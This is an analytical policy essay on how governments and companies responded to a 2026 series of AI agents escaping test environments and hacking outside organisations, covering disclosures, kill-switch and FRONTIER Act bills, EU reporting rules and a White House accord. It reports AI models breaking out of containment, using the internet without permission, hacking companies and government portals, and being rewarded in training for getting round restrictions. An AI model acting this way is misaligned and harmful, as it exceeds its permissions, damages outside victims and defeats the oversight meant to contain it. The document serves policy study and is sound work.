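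Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, which it discovered by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. On 5 August Meta disclosed a break-in. *A timeline of developments in AI safety*, an Associated Press chronology (Ortutay, 2026), reports that the security company Irregular had been running Meta's test and blamed a fault in the test environment that Anthropic had already disclosed. Britain's AI Security Institute also announced a serious containment failure that summer, according to LawAI (2026).

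On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report on the July breach, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* summarises. A monitoring tool had raised an alarm on 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, but on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. A month earlier, an internal team had seen agents using the internet without permission. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting round their restrictions. On 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI's agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

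Older incidents came to light in September. On 18 September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May. On 24 September Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had entered a government portal for health statistics on 18 June. The portal held no personal records. The next day OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used several American government websites in unexpected ways, including the Securities and Exchange Commission's, though it found no evidence of a break-in. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, reported the same day that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office.

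OpenAI then paused the training of its most advanced models. On 28 September it delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had raised safety concerns. No law required either step, and they probably cost more than anything a government imposed in those months. Neither lasted long, since a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was publicly available by November.

### Company announcements and leaks

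| What happened | When | When the public learned | From whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini hacked three companies | May | 18 September | Google, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked |
| OpenAI staff missed warning signs | May and June | 26 August | OpenAI |
| OpenAI agent entered an Australian portal | 18 June | 24 September | Australia's prime minister |
| OpenAI models entered Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 16 and 21 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
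| Anthropic models hacked three organisations | Earlier tests | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Meta model hacked a company | An earlier test | 5 August | Meta |
| OpenAI executives brushed aside safety warnings | Months before the hacks | 29 September | *New York Times* |

The Tuskegee study ran for 40 years before a newspaper exposed it. The AI break-ins with known dates took from three days to about four months to come to light, and the OpenAI executives' conduct stayed hidden for longer. Break-ins came to light soonest where the victim was likely to speak first. Hugging Face had already gone public, informed the police and guessed that a leading AI developer was behind the attack, so OpenAI had little to gain by keeping quiet. The Australian government did not know about its breach until OpenAI told it, and the public did not find out for 14 weeks. Anthropic is the best example of a company volunteering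 bad news, because it searched its old records and contacted the affected organisations itself.

Leaks also exposed the conduct of executives, whereas the companies had mostly described what their models had done. The *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacks began. That is closer to a scandal, while the July announcement was closer to a focusing event. OpenAI's August report narrows the difference, since the company disclosed that it had missed alarms. But an executive who carries on after hearing a warning looks more culpable than an on-call engineer who misjudges an alarm.

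The newspaper's story came out on the day the companies signed their accord at the White House, so the story can hardly have influenced the terms.

### Subpoenas and letters

In the week of OpenAI's August report, Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence. Other state attorneys general asked it to preserve its internal documents. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about plans for a Senate subcommittee to investigate the breach. According to IAPP (2026), he wanted answers to 16 questions by 1 October.

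Of these, only the subpoena is compulsory. Investigations can strongly influence later laws, as the Church Committee's findings did with the wiretap law of 1978. They can also end with a settlement and no new rule.

### The kill-switch bill

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. The published draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face told anyone outside the company about the intrusion (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026), although the sponsors cited the breach when they announced the bill. Moran had also introduced a separate bill on AI incident reporting in late June (Nextgov/FCW, *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*, 2026). In a statement published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, one supporter praised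 the sponsors for acting "before a crisis forces the question".

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. These companies would have to be able to stop the system, cut off its users and shut it down. They would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules through its cybersecurity agency, and would have to consider requiring milder measures as well, such as slowing a system down or limiting who can use it.

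After an incident, the department could order a company to take proportionate action, up to a shutdown. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours and could go to a federal appeals court, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

Covered incidents include a model resisting shutdown, hiding its actions from its monitors or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. They also include unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. These count only if they happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming is a deliberate search for a system's flaws. The July breach grew out of an internal evaluation, so it might not have allowed a shutdown order, according to TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident*.

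OpenAI's critics could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the models had left theirs. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so a court could rule either way. One more sentence in the bill would settle the question, and its absence is further evidence that the drafters did not have this breach in mind.

### The FRONTIER Act

The more ambitious bill is H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on the same day with four colleagues. A developer's duties would grow with its size, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office.

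| Developer | Size | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Also more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, undergo a yearly audit, report catastrophic risks |
| Very large | Also more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent | Give a licensed outside verifier continuous access to its records |

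A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would license the verifiers, set minimum standards for the frameworks and receive the incident reports. A verifier who concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary. The secretary could then suspend work on the model, including its use inside the company, for 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a full one. Catastrophic here means at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident.

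The FRONTIER Act fits the July breach better than the Kill Switch Act does. Its incident reports would cover loss of control, and the sponsors' summary doesn't mention a condition, found in California's law, that someone be harmed. Its duties would also cover models that a company uses only internally.

The act would prohibit states from imposing their own duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting. According to its summary, the targets are the laws of California, New York and Illinois. The act would also make the secretary's emergency order the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This provision would seem to rule out using export controls for that purpose, as the Commerce Department did against Anthropic in June, and it would be hard to combine with the shutdown power that Lieu and Moran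 want to give to Homeland Security.

Most of this predates the breach. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the Great American AI Act, an earlier discussion draft by the same two sponsors that already included incident reporting, outside verifiers and a three-year ban on competing state laws. The file name of the published FRONTIER Act summary is dated 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted its role. Trahan had wanted the law before the breach, which she presented as possibly the first in a series of worsening accidents.

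The breach has prompted at least one attempt to change the text of the FRONTIER Act. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reports that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and co-sponsor, wanted to add clauses on containing models and wanted a committee to take up the bill in September. If the final bill includes his clauses, the breach will have affected it much as the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths affected the drug bill of 1938, though to a much smaller degree.

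### Where the bills stand

On 6 August Rep. Ted Lieu told CNBC that Congress needed to pass the kill-switch bill this year because of the hacks (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). In early September LegiScan's tracking page for the bill, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), showed only its introduction and its referral to two House committees. On 17 September *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. IAPP's reporters thought the chance of any AI safety law before the November elections might be remote.

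Lawmakers kept making new proposals. In October a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers, and the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

Bills that have not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Their sponsors can introduce them again, but they would have to start over in a new House.

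### What European law already required

The European Union already had a reporting rule in force when the Hugging Face breach occurred. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the duty, which requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for such models. OpenAI informed the AI Office about the breach, so a rule written in anticipation of harm brought regulators information without a new law.

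Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the July breach was reportable but that future incidents might not be. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* explains two possible gaps in the rules, using a case in which OpenAI's agents took over a wiki. First, the EU's voluntary code of practice gives companies that sign it five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, but it sets no obvious deadline for reporting a model that misbehaves without stealing or damaging anything. Second, the reporting duties begin when a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI blamed the Hugging Face breach chiefly on a research model it had never released.

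American law left a wider gap. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) treat the July breach as proof that information-sharing rules need to improve. Both systems have the same weakness because legislators expected the danger to come from products in customers' hands, but the accident happened in the laboratory.

### The White House accord

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document calling for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding and mentions future "laws or regulations" only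 vaguely.

People already disagree about what the accord amounts to. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, the president's adviser, said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. Sacks's view implies that the accord replaces legislation, whereas Amodei's implies that it is a first draft of it.

The White House has since added dates. Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. This sequence is a little odd, because the auditors are due a month before the standards they are supposed to apply.

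| Response | Legal force | Drafted before or after the July breach | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU reporting duty | Binding | Before | In force, and OpenAI has reported |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary to sign | Before | OpenAI has signed |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Binding | Before | In force in California, from January 2027 in the others |
| Kill Switch Act | Would bind | Before | Introduced 23 July |
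| FRONTIER Act | Would bind | Mostly before | In committee in early September |
| Containment clauses | Would bind | After | Proposed in August |
| Alabama's subpoena | Binding on OpenAI | After | Sent in August |
| Hawley's questions | Voluntary | After | Answers due 1 October |
| Democrats' liability draft | Would bind | Published after | Circulated in October |
| White House accord | Voluntary | After | Signed 29 September, first deadline 31 December |

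The laws already passed and most of the text of the two federal bills were written before the breach. Alabama's subpoena is the only later response that is binding so far, and it applies to one company.

### A warning shot that is working

The day after OpenAI's hacking incident was announced, Kahn and Forlini (2026) asked in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* whether it would finally produce AI safety regulation. People who think it is doing so can point to a change in how the press and policymakers react to such incidents. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* describes GTG-1002, an earlier hacking operation in which Anthropic's Claude did much of the work under a human operator, and which had dropped out of the news by the new year. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had escaped a test environment and posted on public web pages without being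 instructed to. According to the same essay, these earlier incidents drew little or no reaction from the press or policymakers.

By comparison, the July breach led to two bipartisan bills within two days, a subpoena within five weeks and a presidential accord within ten. An outside victim came forward, and disclosures by other companies kept people paying attention. As Birkland would expect, the breach gave better arguments to people who already wanted change, including Lieu, Moran, Obernolte and Trahan.

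The argument is weaker than it sounds because the bills would have appeared anyway. A draft dated 13 July and a summary dated 21 July were days from publication regardless of what happened at Hugging Face. So far, the breach has led only to attention, some proposed clauses, and several companies' willingness to search their own records.

### A warning shot that self-regulation absorbs

According to Basu, the accord formalises industry self-regulation as Washington's answer to the failures. In a 1967 precedent, President Johnson quickly ended the CIA's secret funding of students but left the agency's supervision unchanged.

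The accord could work the same way. If the companies announce their auditors on time, opponents of the FRONTIER Act can say that the problem is under control. The companies' record of keeping promises is not reassuring either. KQED cites a warning by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that many of them are quietly retreating from earlier commitments. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* said in July that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the breach implied.

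However, voluntary commitments have sometimes become law, as the large developers' promises did in California's SB 53. If an accord specifies auditors and standards, a legislator could later write them into a bill. Much depends on whether outsiders can tell if the companies have kept the accord.

### Klonick's warning about hype

Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University, thinks the danger is a bad law. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026), she argues that OpenAI described its own failure as proof of its models' power. The company had lowered the safeguards and set up the test environment badly, but its announcement focused on how capable and determined the models were. She borrows the historian Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims about itself and so also serves as advertising. She does not accuse OpenAI of staging the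 breach, only of using it to its advantage as it prepared to sell shares to the public.

She worries that the story people believe will determine the remedy. A story about an overpowering machine leads to a kill switch, while one about a company that cut corners leads to mandatory incident reports, independent audits of how companies test and contain models, liability for harm to outsiders, and security standards for internal testing. She thinks a bad choice would be hard to reverse, and gives the example of website cookie notices, which few people defend and nobody has managed to remove.

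OpenAI's August report supports much of this. Staff saw the alarm and let the test continue. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) also calls the breach a major security failure that the company turned into a publicity opportunity, but adds that its implications are real and extend beyond one company. Her contrast is weak on this point because carelessness and capability both contributed. The models did find ways out that nobody had shown them, and OpenAI's training had rewarded such behaviour. Similar break-ins at Anthropic, Meta and Google suggest that the problem goes beyond one badly configured test, though a shared testing contractor explains some of them.

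She is also harsher on Congress than its bills justify. Hype about this breach cannot have inspired a kill-switch bill that was drafted before the public knew of it. The FRONTIER Act, which she does not discuss, contains much of what she calls the "unglamorous agenda", including reports, audits and coverage of internal use. It omits liability, but the October draft addresses it. Her warning would apply best if Congress passed Lieu and Moran's bill, felt that it had acted, and stopped there.

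### The victim's view

Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, sounded almost admiring of the breach, calling it "quite mind-blowing" that the models had acted alone. He also said that no single firm working in secret would solve AI safety, a view that suits his company, which distributes open models. By August he wanted consequences for such attacks and mandatory public reporting of them, but he did not support the kill-switch bill (The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks*).

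His company's experience gives him a reason beyond commercial interest. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that its investigators first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the work because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The team used an open model instead. Rules that gave officials or developers more power to cut off access might also cut off defenders, unless the rules included an exception for them.

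The victim, the critic of hype and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act all want mandatory reporting. They disagree mainly about emergency shutdown powers.

### Scoring the episode

The Option Space's five conditions for an international agreement and Chatham House's four for lasting reform can serve as questions about the breach.

| Condition | Held by December 2026? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Expert body with standing | Partly | The EU has its AI Office, but no world body has authority over developers |
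| Clear cause | Mostly | OpenAI published a detailed account, though people dispute how much to blame the company |
| Harm across borders | Barely | An Australian portal and a German wiki, with little damage |
| Governments' interests aligned | No | The United States and China each see the other as the obstacle |
| Workable solution ready | Yes at home | Two bills and three state laws, but no comparable treaty text |
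| People see a collective crisis | Partly | Several developers had similar failures, but some critics see ordinary bad engineering |
| Accepted authority that can act fast | Partly | The Commerce Department acted in June, and critics questioned its legal process |
| Laws and procedures in place | Partly | They exist, but fit badly with accidents inside a laboratory |
| Participants want to keep the reform | Too early to say | There is no binding reform yet to keep |

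By these criteria, an international agreement looks unlikely, but a national law looks possible. The most similar earlier case is the WannaCry attack, which did far more damage than the July breach but changed very little internationally.

The marks deserve little weight because one more incident could change several of them. For example, a breach that shut down hospitals in three countries would change at least four rows.

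### Four and a half months

By early December, four and a half months had passed since OpenAI's announcement. Few of the laws that earlier scandals and disasters helped to pass were finished that quickly. President Bush signed the Patriot Act 45 days after the September 11 attacks, and Kennedy signed the 1962 drug amendments less than three months after the *Washington Post* story about thalidomide. The two conventions on nuclear accidents came five months after Chernobyl. The 1938 drug law took more than eight months from the first reported deaths, and the Oil Pollution Act and the Senate intelligence committee took about 17 months each. The National Research Act and the USA FREEDOM Act each took two years, and the wiretap law took nearly four years. California's law on companion chatbots came about a year after Sewell Setzer's mother sued.

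It is therefore too early to say that the breach has failed to prompt legislation. But somebody had already drafted most of the contents of the quick laws, as in the present case. Two federal bills were in print by 23 July, so Congress could have moved as fast as it did in 1962. The smaller harm may explain why it didn't. Thalidomide had caused thousands of severe birth defects, while the agents at Hugging Face had copied four private collections of code.

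## Should AI policy wait for a scandal, prepare for one, or act first?

If Congress doesn't pass a law in response to the July breach, a binding federal rule will need either another shock or circumstances like those that let governments act early on gene splicing and blinding lasers. AI meets some of the eight conditions that helped in those cases, and more of them within the United States than between the United States and China.

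Only a few companies can train the most capable models, and their leaders know one another. These companies all need advanced chips, which come from a small number of suppliers. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes proposals to control chips much as governments control uranium, because officials can trace a physical object more easily than data or algorithms. Chips therefore give governments a way to control AI development, but governments have mostly used it against rivals. In November the United States and eight partners agreed to protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*, but protecting the supply of chips does not limit what buyers train with them.

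The clearest difference from the early cases is the amount of money at stake. In 1974 no company had yet sold a product made by gene splicing. Anthropic alone was worth more than two trillion dollars when it sold shares to the public in 2026, according to Channel 4 News (Kennedy, 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*). Older models can do many jobs, but nothing replaces the newest ones as cheaply as pump sprays replaced CFC aerosols.

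The companies may still gain from restraint that binds them all, as DuPont did. On 12 September Dario Amodei called on AI firms to slow down, a few days after a researcher quit the industry and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed. But The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026) found it unclear how far any of them would go. Each can sincerely want a general slowdown and still keep going until somebody can check that the others are slowing down too.

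| Condition | Inside the United States | Between the United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| Choke point | Partly | Partly |
| Few actors who know one another | Yes | Partly |
| Little money at stake | No | No |
| Affordable substitute | Partly | Partly |
| Clear mechanism | Partly | Partly |
| Trusted forum | Partly | No |
| Rivals gain from restraint | Partly | Partly |
| Recent related scandal | Yes | Partly |

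The mechanism is rated only "partly" because everyone can now see how an agent escapes from a test, but experts still dispute whether such escapes could lead to mass deaths. The pattern in the American column looks most like that of virus research in 2014, when accidents led to a quick pause and then a weak review. The Montreal Protocol is a more hopeful comparison, since governments adopted it even though a lot of money was at stake. But those governments had a trusted forum, and Chatham House concludes that no international institution yet looks well suited to handling an AI crisis.

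### How far the analogies carry

Comparing AI with CFCs or viruses is useful only if old cases can teach something about a new technology. To examine this for the most popular comparison, Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics object that AI has thousands of purposes, while a nuclear weapon has one. Companies run AI, whereas governments ran the early nuclear programmes. Nobody doubted what the bomb could do after Hiroshima, but people still disagree about what AI can do.

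Hatz accepts these differences and argues that a comparison can help without a close match. In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States offered to hand its nuclear technology to an international body. The Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The superpowers agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons only after each had become vulnerable to the other. This history can serve as a warning against any AI treaty that would freeze one country's lead, even if AI is unlike a bomb. The comparison also helps by showing where AI differs from nuclear weapons. Chips give off no radiation for an inspector to detect, and anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it, so controlling the hardware would achieve less than controlling uranium did.

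The review has its own selection problem. Hatz included only works that set out to learn from nuclear history, so they were likely to find lessons in it. There has also been only one nuclear age, so we can't compare it with one that happened without the Cold War.

Lessons about politics probably carry over better than lessons about technology. An AI bill has to get through the same Congress as the drug bills did, and its members lose interest about as quickly. But AI changes much faster than medicine did. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei contrasts the speed of AI with the slowness of political institutions, noting that in four years models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. The 1938 drug bill spent five years in Congress and still covered about the same kinds of medicine at the end, whereas an AI bill that took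 as long would describe models nobody used any more.

### Waiting for evidence

The case for waiting is strongest when a rule would ban something. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write of the risk from human-level AI, "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions." They think policymakers should not commit themselves based on speculative estimates. People who draft rules early also make mistakes. The European Commission's 2021 draft left out general-purpose models, and California's definition of a reportable incident misses most escapes that hurt nobody. A mistaken ban also delays the banned model's benefits, such as new medicines, and people seldom notice the delay.

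Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that demanding evidence first can prevent anyone from gathering it. Companies hold most of the evidence and publish what suits them. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot began to threaten its users. The company fixed the problem and never published a report on how it had come about. A good safety record can mislead too, since the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it was destroyed in 1986. Casper and colleagues also found that five of the seventeen researchers behind a prominent call for evidence-based AI policy had unlisted ties to companies, including Meta, that new rules might affect. (The article later added a general note about unlisted affiliations.)

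Casper and colleagues add that the tobacco industry's defenders used the same language, and they invite readers to guess whether such remarks were about AI. In one of them, a cancer doctor told Congress in 1965 to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". The game is clever but proves little, because honest sceptics ask for evidence too, and anyone who had asked for it before the swine flu vaccinations of 1976 would have been right.

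Casper and colleagues make a better argument by distinguishing two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do, as a ban on a food ingredient does. Process rules limit how they do it, and often just require them to write things down, as nutrition labelling rules do. Casper and colleagues concede that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because those produce the missing knowledge. Companies with no duty to keep records have a motive not to, and lawyers advise engineers to be careful about putting dangers in writing because it could be used against the company in court.

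They list 15 such measures, among them registering models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. In February 2025 they judged that the European Union had nine fully in place and five partly in place, while the United States had one, a government institute that studies AI safety. California, New York and Illinois have since adopted several of the others. Center for AI Policy's *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* (2024) makes the same case for reporting duties, and points out that geologists were reasonably confident Mount St. Helens would erupt although it had been quiet for over a century. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because geologists had seen plenty of other volcanoes erupt.

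The events of July support Casper and colleagues' main point. Anthropic's old test records and OpenAI's missed alarm show that companies already had the evidence in their files while legislators were asking for it.

They are too quick, though, to call the risk of unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible". Research review boards began as a process rule too, and Zachary Schrag complains that they have held up harmless interviews for decades. The reply also doesn't answer the sceptics' argument against bans. A sceptic could consistently support California's SB 53, which mostly requires publication and reporting, and oppose SB 1047, which would have kept some models off the market.

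### Preparing for the window

Other people accept that a big reform may have to wait for a crisis but want the work done beforehand. Chatham House observes that past crises have not reliably produced good governance, but have often produced "governance of some kind". *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) proposes improving the quality of that governance by settling as much as possible in advance.

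To prepare for a scandal, governments would draft agreements now and keep them ready. Chatham House recommends fixing the scope, the main duties and the means of enforcement, and writing the rest in modules so that negotiators can pick the ones that fit. National governments would also prepare emergency powers to demand data from a company or temporarily restrict its operations, with courts to limit those powers. Companies would build in kill switches and "circuit breakers" that stop a model from giving dangerous information, such as the missing step in making a biological weapon. Allied governments would practise investigating an incident together, because a dispute over its cause can wreck cooperation, as the one over the origin of Covid-19 did.

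Crisis exercises suggest that governments need to prepare in advance. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which participants acted out an AI crisis. International negotiations were too slow to help during the simulated crisis, and governments depended on what the developer chose to tell them.

The historical case for preparing is good, since Kefauver's drug bill and the Patriot Act both drew on proposals that were ready before the crisis. The Patriot Act is also the best counterargument, because preparation helps whoever has done it, including people whose proposals have little to do with the disaster. *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, by gabsherm, adds that there is very little research on how advocates can best use a crisis, even outside AI.

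Having a draft ready is not enough, either. The Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act were ready in July, and neither is law. Chatham House's example of a dormant draft is an amendment to phase down HFCs, the gases that had replaced CFCs. American officials wrote it years before governments adopted it in Kigali in 2016. The draft clearly saved time, but it was adopted because political opinion shifted, not because of a disaster. Preparing for such shifts may be more useful than preparing for disasters.

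The closest thing to a prepared arrangement between the rival powers is a few months old. After a September summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). The channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Later that month, the two presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, again without explaining how (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

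### Which incidents should raise an alarm?

A hotline is of little use unless both sides know when to use it. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs international attention and tests them on ten real or alleged cases. The criteria include whether AI helped to cause the event, whether it resembles earlier ones, how severe and reversible the harm is, and whether it could cross a border. An incident qualifies immediately, without most of these questions, if a model helps with a chemical or biological weapon, a model is stolen, or a developer loses control of one, even if no one is hurt. This idea comes from the World Health Organization, which requires governments to report even a single case of smallpox.

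The criteria classed five of the ten cases as needing international coordination and two as worth an alert. They excluded the other three, including an alleged ricin plot in which AI's involvement was unconfirmed. Gomez and colleagues tested their own criteria on cases they had picked, so the results cannot show how well other assessors would do. The exercise was more useful for exposing gaps in existing laws.

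One gap is that California's definition of a catastrophe leaves out harm spread across many small incidents. It requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. At the peak of the Grok scandal, users were making about 6,700 sexual images an hour without the subjects' consent, but no single image would come near that threshold. European rules for banks and insurers deal with this problem by making firms add together computer failures that share a cause.

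Another gap concerns harm that never becomes a distinct event. OpenAI has estimated that around 500,000 people a week who use ChatGPT show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Nobody knows how many of them the chatbot made worse. An alert triggered by the mere existence of such harm would never switch off, so Gomez and colleagues suggest one triggered by abnormal changes in the rate, which is how banks monitor fraud losses. That would first require agreement on what to count. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish figures on troubling conversations, but they define them differently.

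### Acting first

Slow harm of this kind is one of the two best arguments for acting before a scandal. Its victims are easy to overlook, as the victims of asbestos were. If chatbots gradually damage the mental health or judgement of millions of users, there may never be a single event that makes the news.

The other argument is that some harms are too large to learn from. Reformers after Elixir Sulfanilamide could protect future patients, but human extinction would leave no one to write a better law. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has warned that the race between AI companies risks extinction (Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*). In NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, he asks governments to "set acceptable levels of risk" for each kind of consequence, although he thinks it may take a disaster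 to make them regulate. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped create modern AI, told Channel 4 News in November that an AI Chernobyl is coming.

Nuclear regulators already work somewhat as Russell proposes. An operator has to show that certain risks stay below a limit fixed in advance, and some of the works Hatz reviewed propose the same rule for AI developers. Engineers can estimate the risk from a reactor partly because they know how often its pumps and valves fail, but nobody has comparable figures for a model that might deceive its testers. A regulator would therefore have to either refuse every model or accept the developer's guess.

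Sceptics also reply, more broadly, that "we may not get a second chance" can justify almost any precaution. Officials could have said it about swine flu in 1976. The answer is to ask how costly and permanent a precaution is. Testing hacking agents on computers with no internet connection costs little, and a company can reconnect them the next day. Stopping all frontier training would cost a great deal, so the evidence for it would have to be much stronger.

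Acting first also faces political opposition. In September, President Trump blamed exaggerated fears about AI on "very negative forces", while the heads of three leading companies were calling for a slowdown. Those who want to act first therefore have to win votes without a disaster. The sponsors of SB 53 did so only after giving up most of what they had wanted.

### Hoping for a disaster

After years of losing votes, advocates of AI safety rules may be tempted to hope for a small disaster. Holly Elmore, whose hypothetical example of hospital deaths illustrates how a warning can fail, calls this hope callous and refuses to share it. Her objection seems right, but it doesn't apply to planning for a disaster, since a hospital can rehearse for a train crash without wanting one. People who want to prevent harm report a small fault when they find it, but hoping for a useful accident gives them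 a reason to leave the fault alone, or to exaggerate the accident afterwards.

Hoping for a scandal is also unwise because it would certainly harm its victims but might not lead to reform. Even large disasters often change little. If reform did come, it could be the wrong one, because officials in a crisis seek powers they already wanted, and people excluded from the process get rules that others wrote. Chatham House notes that poorer countries hurt by the 2008 financial crisis had little say in the new banking rules that followed.

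A law aimed at China is one likely form of misdirection with AI. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, urges governments to take Anthropic's warnings seriously without using them as cover for entrenching American developers or escalating the rivalry with Beijing. A fearful public might accept either as a safety measure. Emergency shutdown powers could also lock out defenders, as Hugging Face's experience suggests. Legislators are more likely to notice such problems if they write the powers when there is no crisis.

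### Three clauses in one law

Incident reporting, trigger clauses and expiry dates let legislators do some of this work early without claiming to know the future. With a trigger clause, a legislature passes a rule now that takes effect only when a measurement crosses a threshold. A hypothetical law on AI agents that escape their test environments shows how the three fit together.

Suppose the law requires every frontier developer to report each agent escape to a regulator within 72 hours, even if it does no damage, and to report each quarter how many tests it ran. In the first quarter, the developers report 6 escapes in 2 million test runs, or 3 per million. The law sets the trigger at three times that rate, 9 per million, for two quarters in a row.

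| Quarter | Test runs | Escapes | Escapes per million runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 million | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 2.5 million | 10 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 million | 30 | 10 |
| 4 | 3 million | 33 | 11 |

At the end of the fourth quarter, a stricter clause takes effect without a new vote. Developers may then test their models' hacking skills only on computers with no outside connection, and an independent inspector must check the setup first. The clause lapses after 18 months unless the legislature renews it. The reporting duty has no expiry date.

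The reporting duty is meant to prevent the kind of long silence that let the Tuskegee study and the CIA's domestic spying continue. A developer is often the first to know that a model has escaped and, as Gomez and colleagues point out, has the least reason to report it.

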